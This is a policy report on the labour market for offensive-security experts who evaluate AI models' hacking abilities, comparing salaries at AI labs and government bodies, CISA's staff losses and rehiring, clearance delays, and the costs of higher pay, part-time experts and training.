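AI laboratories pay more and don't ask for a clearance. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* role is for people with deep security expertise who have also done research with AI agents, and the posting lists exploit development and contest results as advantages. Anthropic sponsors visas, but recruits have to live in San Francisco. Its *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* role is for someone to run the whole programme.

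An AI lab job with "cybersecurity" in its title doesn't always suit a hacker. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) mostly involves building safeguards against misuse and trying to break them. It requires experience in deep learning and lists a security background as "nice to have". A former operator who has never trained a model probably wouldn't get the job. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) covers severe risks more broadly.

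Among the testing firms, Irregular seeks people who have found vulnerabilities, analysed malware or written contest puzzles for a role in Tel Aviv (*Cyber Researcher*, 2026). Evolve Security's *Senior Application Security Tester & AI Red Team Subject Matter Expert* (2026) combines ordinary penetration tests with building the firm's AI testing service. The non-profit METR says in *Careers* that its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI laboratories.

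Universities and research institutes pay much less. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, advertised a fixed-term post on using AI to protect critical infrastructure. It also advertised for an offensive security researcher, accepting certificates or practical experience instead of academic qualifications.

| Employer | Post | Date in 2026 | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|---|
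| AI Security Institute | Cyber team, all levels | Late in the year | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| NIST | Senior cyber offense specialist | February | $121,785 to $197,200 |
| Anthropic | Cyber red-team researcher | March | $320,000 to $850,000 |
| Anthropic | Same post, later copy | April | $320,000 to $485,000 |
| Anthropic | Head of cyber red team | August | $485,000 to $690,000 |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity risk researcher | February | $295,000 to $445,000, plus shares |
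| OpenAI | Preparedness researcher | January | $310,000 to $460,000, plus shares |
| Evolve Security | Senior tester and AI specialist | May | $160,000 to $210,000 |
| Irregular | Cyber researcher | June | Not stated |
| The Alan Turing Institute | Cyber research engineer | September | £45,505 to £51,241 |

Anthropic's lowest advertised salary is 62% above the US centre's highest. Anthropic's upper limit fell between March and April. The April range ends exactly where the range for the head of the team begins, so the March advertisement may have covered more senior people too, and the drop may not be a pay cut.

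Britain has found it easier to build a team because its institute has a larger budget for posts and looser rules about who can apply. The institute has more than three times the US centre's staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Pay doesn't explain the difference, since the top British salary is about $189,000 at $1.30 to the pound, slightly less than the American maximum.

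### Where hiring gets stuck

Government agencies struggle to fill permanent posts because the pay is low and hiring is slow. *Forging the Future* (Gorak, 2026) puts the time to hire a civilian for a Pentagon cyber job at 75 days, and a candidate with an offer from a laboratory may not wait that long. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that testers are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would double the US centre's budget to $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. A larger budget would pay for more people, but the centre would still struggle to hire the best ones if it couldn't offer anyone more than $197,200.

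Kratsios wants people to serve short tours of duty instead. The government's main programme of this kind is Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management launched in 2025 to bring 1,000 private-sector technologists into federal IT jobs for two years. By mid-June 2026 it had hired about 250 people, but only 100 had started work, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers*. By late November it had hired nearly 500.

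Tech Force recruits engineers for a wide range of government projects, so most of them probably couldn't judge an intrusion. The Pentagon's planned version, tentatively called War Force, might be better suited to the work, but an official there said that bringing in people with the right clearances was already a challenge. A six-month wait for a clearance would use up a quarter of a two-year tour. People who expect to return to an AI laboratory afterwards also have a reason not to annoy it.

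Secondments, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed time, avoid some of these delays. The British institute takes secondees, and ExecutiveGov reported that the US centre planned to use guest researchers and work with non-profits. NIST's call for outside experts included tests in which people help a model look for vulnerabilities and write exploits.

The organization lending staff usually needs the same people, though. Cyber Command would find it hard to spare one of its two dozen master operators for six months. It might spare a team for a few days, because CYBERCOM 2.0 alternates missions with periods of training. Operators could attack a tester's practice network during that training, which would give the tester a human baseline without anyone changing jobs.

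Reservists already hold clearances and keep their civilian jobs, so in principle they suit this work. Some Air National Guard members already work for Cyber Command this way. But a typical reservist serves only about 39 days a year, or roughly 310 hours, and their units have other uses for that time. None of the advertised posts offers entry through reserve duty. China seems to use part-timers more freely. FedTech (2024) describes how China's military supplements its cyber forces with reserves, militias and university staff, whereas the United States can't reassign civilians as it can service members.

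Paid studies are the quickest way to hire people, because nobody has to leave a job, but participants tend to have limited time. The minimum time commitment that Lyptus Research asked for is enough for several short tasks but not for one that takes a week. Participants may also need their employer's consent, and they can't work on classified material without a clearance and a secure place to work.

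An agency can get cleared people from a contractor without processing each one from the start, if the contractor already has suitable staff and a contract. If the contractor lacks the staff, it has to recruit from the same small group as everyone else, which causes delays. The agency also needs an employee who can judge whether the contractor's test is any good. The agency's own employees may have financial conflicts too, but the US centre's job advertisement required recruits to disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year after that.

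### CISA's losses and rehiring

CISA has had to rebuild its own workforce while helping the NSA build the classified test of AI models. It had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 in the latest count reported in MeriTalk's *Mullin* in June 2026. More left during a 76-day shutdown of its parent, the Department of Homeland Security. About 600 people had taken a second buyout offer, and virtually all of its senior officials had left, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

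*One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reported that the cuts also reached recent hires who were still on probation, including members of CISA's red teams. They were some of the few CISA employees whose job was to imitate an attacker, and they would have been useful in judging AI hacking. Bhakta doesn't say how many left.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said on 9 June 2026 that the agency had begun hiring for 329 posts and would have made 180 tentative offers by the end of the month, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) noted that the agency was taking on new AI security duties while short of staff. Later in June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin raised the target to about 600 and said the hiring could take a year or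 longer.

Three months after the hiring push began, about 250 recruits were still waiting. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reported that CISA had screened and hired them and that they needed their clearances. Cybersecurity Dive said they had tentative offers and were waiting for a start date. A tentative offer can still fall through, so the difference matters to a recruit deciding whether to quit a current job. CISA also wanted more staff for the overworked offices that handle tasks such as clearances, so the staff shortage may have been slowing the hiring meant to fix it.

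By 25 November CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to add over 400 more in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The administration had also waived limits on CISA's hiring. But according to a congressional hearing six days earlier, CISA had about 2,300 people, nearly 1,000 fewer than in January 2025. Adding 400 would bring it to about 2,700, short of the 2,800 that Mullin said it probably needed, even if nobody else left.

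Mullin also said that CISA was "about half-staffed", but it had about four-fifths of the 2,800 people he estimated it needed. The shortage was still serious, and the administration was inconsistent about fixing it, since its 2027 budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 more posts. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic in Maryland, told Bhakta that the government's treatment of its employees had made it unlikely to attract professionals.

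CISA has one advantage over the Commerce Department's testing centre because Homeland Security has a special pay system for cyber staff. In a November 2025 memo, CISA planned to use the system more widely to hire "at market rates", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) put applications at nearly 25,000 since November 2021. Many applicants may have lacked the right skills, but the number suggests that selecting and processing applicants is at least as big a problem as attracting them.

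Hiring 600 people also may not restore CISA's ability to judge an attack. In September its hiring priorities were its three operational divisions, regional advisers and support offices. It hasn't said publicly how many recruits will join red teams or work on the AI test. Andersen said Trump's AI order would change the minimum skills CISA needs, so some new staff may have different backgrounds from those who left.

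### Higher pay, part-time help or training?

The table shows several ways a tester could spend an extra $400,000. It uses the lower private salary that Senator Gillibrand cited, the top hourly rate in the Stanford study, the Army's estimate of the cost of replacing an operator, and Evolve Security's salary range.

| Approach | What $400,000 buys | Time before they can help |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a private-sector salary | One expert for a year, about 2,000 hours | About 75 days to hire, plus any wait for a clearance |
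| Hire part-time experts | 20 people for 100 hours each | A few weeks, if their employers agree † |
| Train a new operator | One newly qualified operator | Up to three years or so |
| Hire senior penetration testers and teach them AI testing | About two people for a year | Several months † |

Part-time help looks like the best value for a tester that needs results soon. Twenty people are almost enough for a reliable human baseline, which one full-time expert can't provide. A mixed group can also include both a phone specialist and a former operator, who would never take the same job. If each person needs ten hours to learn how the test works, though, the tester loses 200 of the 2,000 hours.

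Someone still has to choose these specialists, check their work and notice when their other employer has an interest in the result. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security researcher* describes a role that includes this kind of work, in which the researcher may coordinate internal and outside experts as they explore what a model can do. The role required at least four days a week for two years. A permanent team could be small, but it would need enough expertise to disagree with the specialists it hires.

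Higher pay makes the most sense for the few people who run such a team or who know how intruders avoid detection. It can draw someone out of a private job fairly quickly, but when one government body outbids another, it only moves an expert from one to the other.

Training is the only approach in the table that adds operators, but it is too slow to help with the next few models. At the recent rate of progress, the length of task that AI can do will grow from three hours to about 240 in three years. Scholarships are slow too. Under CyberCorps, a US government programme that pays for cybersecurity degrees, students must work for the government for as long as their scholarship lasted (Crawford, 2024, *The Core of Federal Cyber Talent*). A student who began a two-year award this autumn would start work in 2028 and could leave in 2030 without having learned to conduct an intrusion.

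Hiring people who already have some hacking experience is faster. A penetration tester with a year's experience, the kind of candidate the British institute says it will consider, could help build practice networks almost immediately. A former operator who comes in a few days a month could teach the tester about evasion on the job, within the limits of what the operator may discuss.
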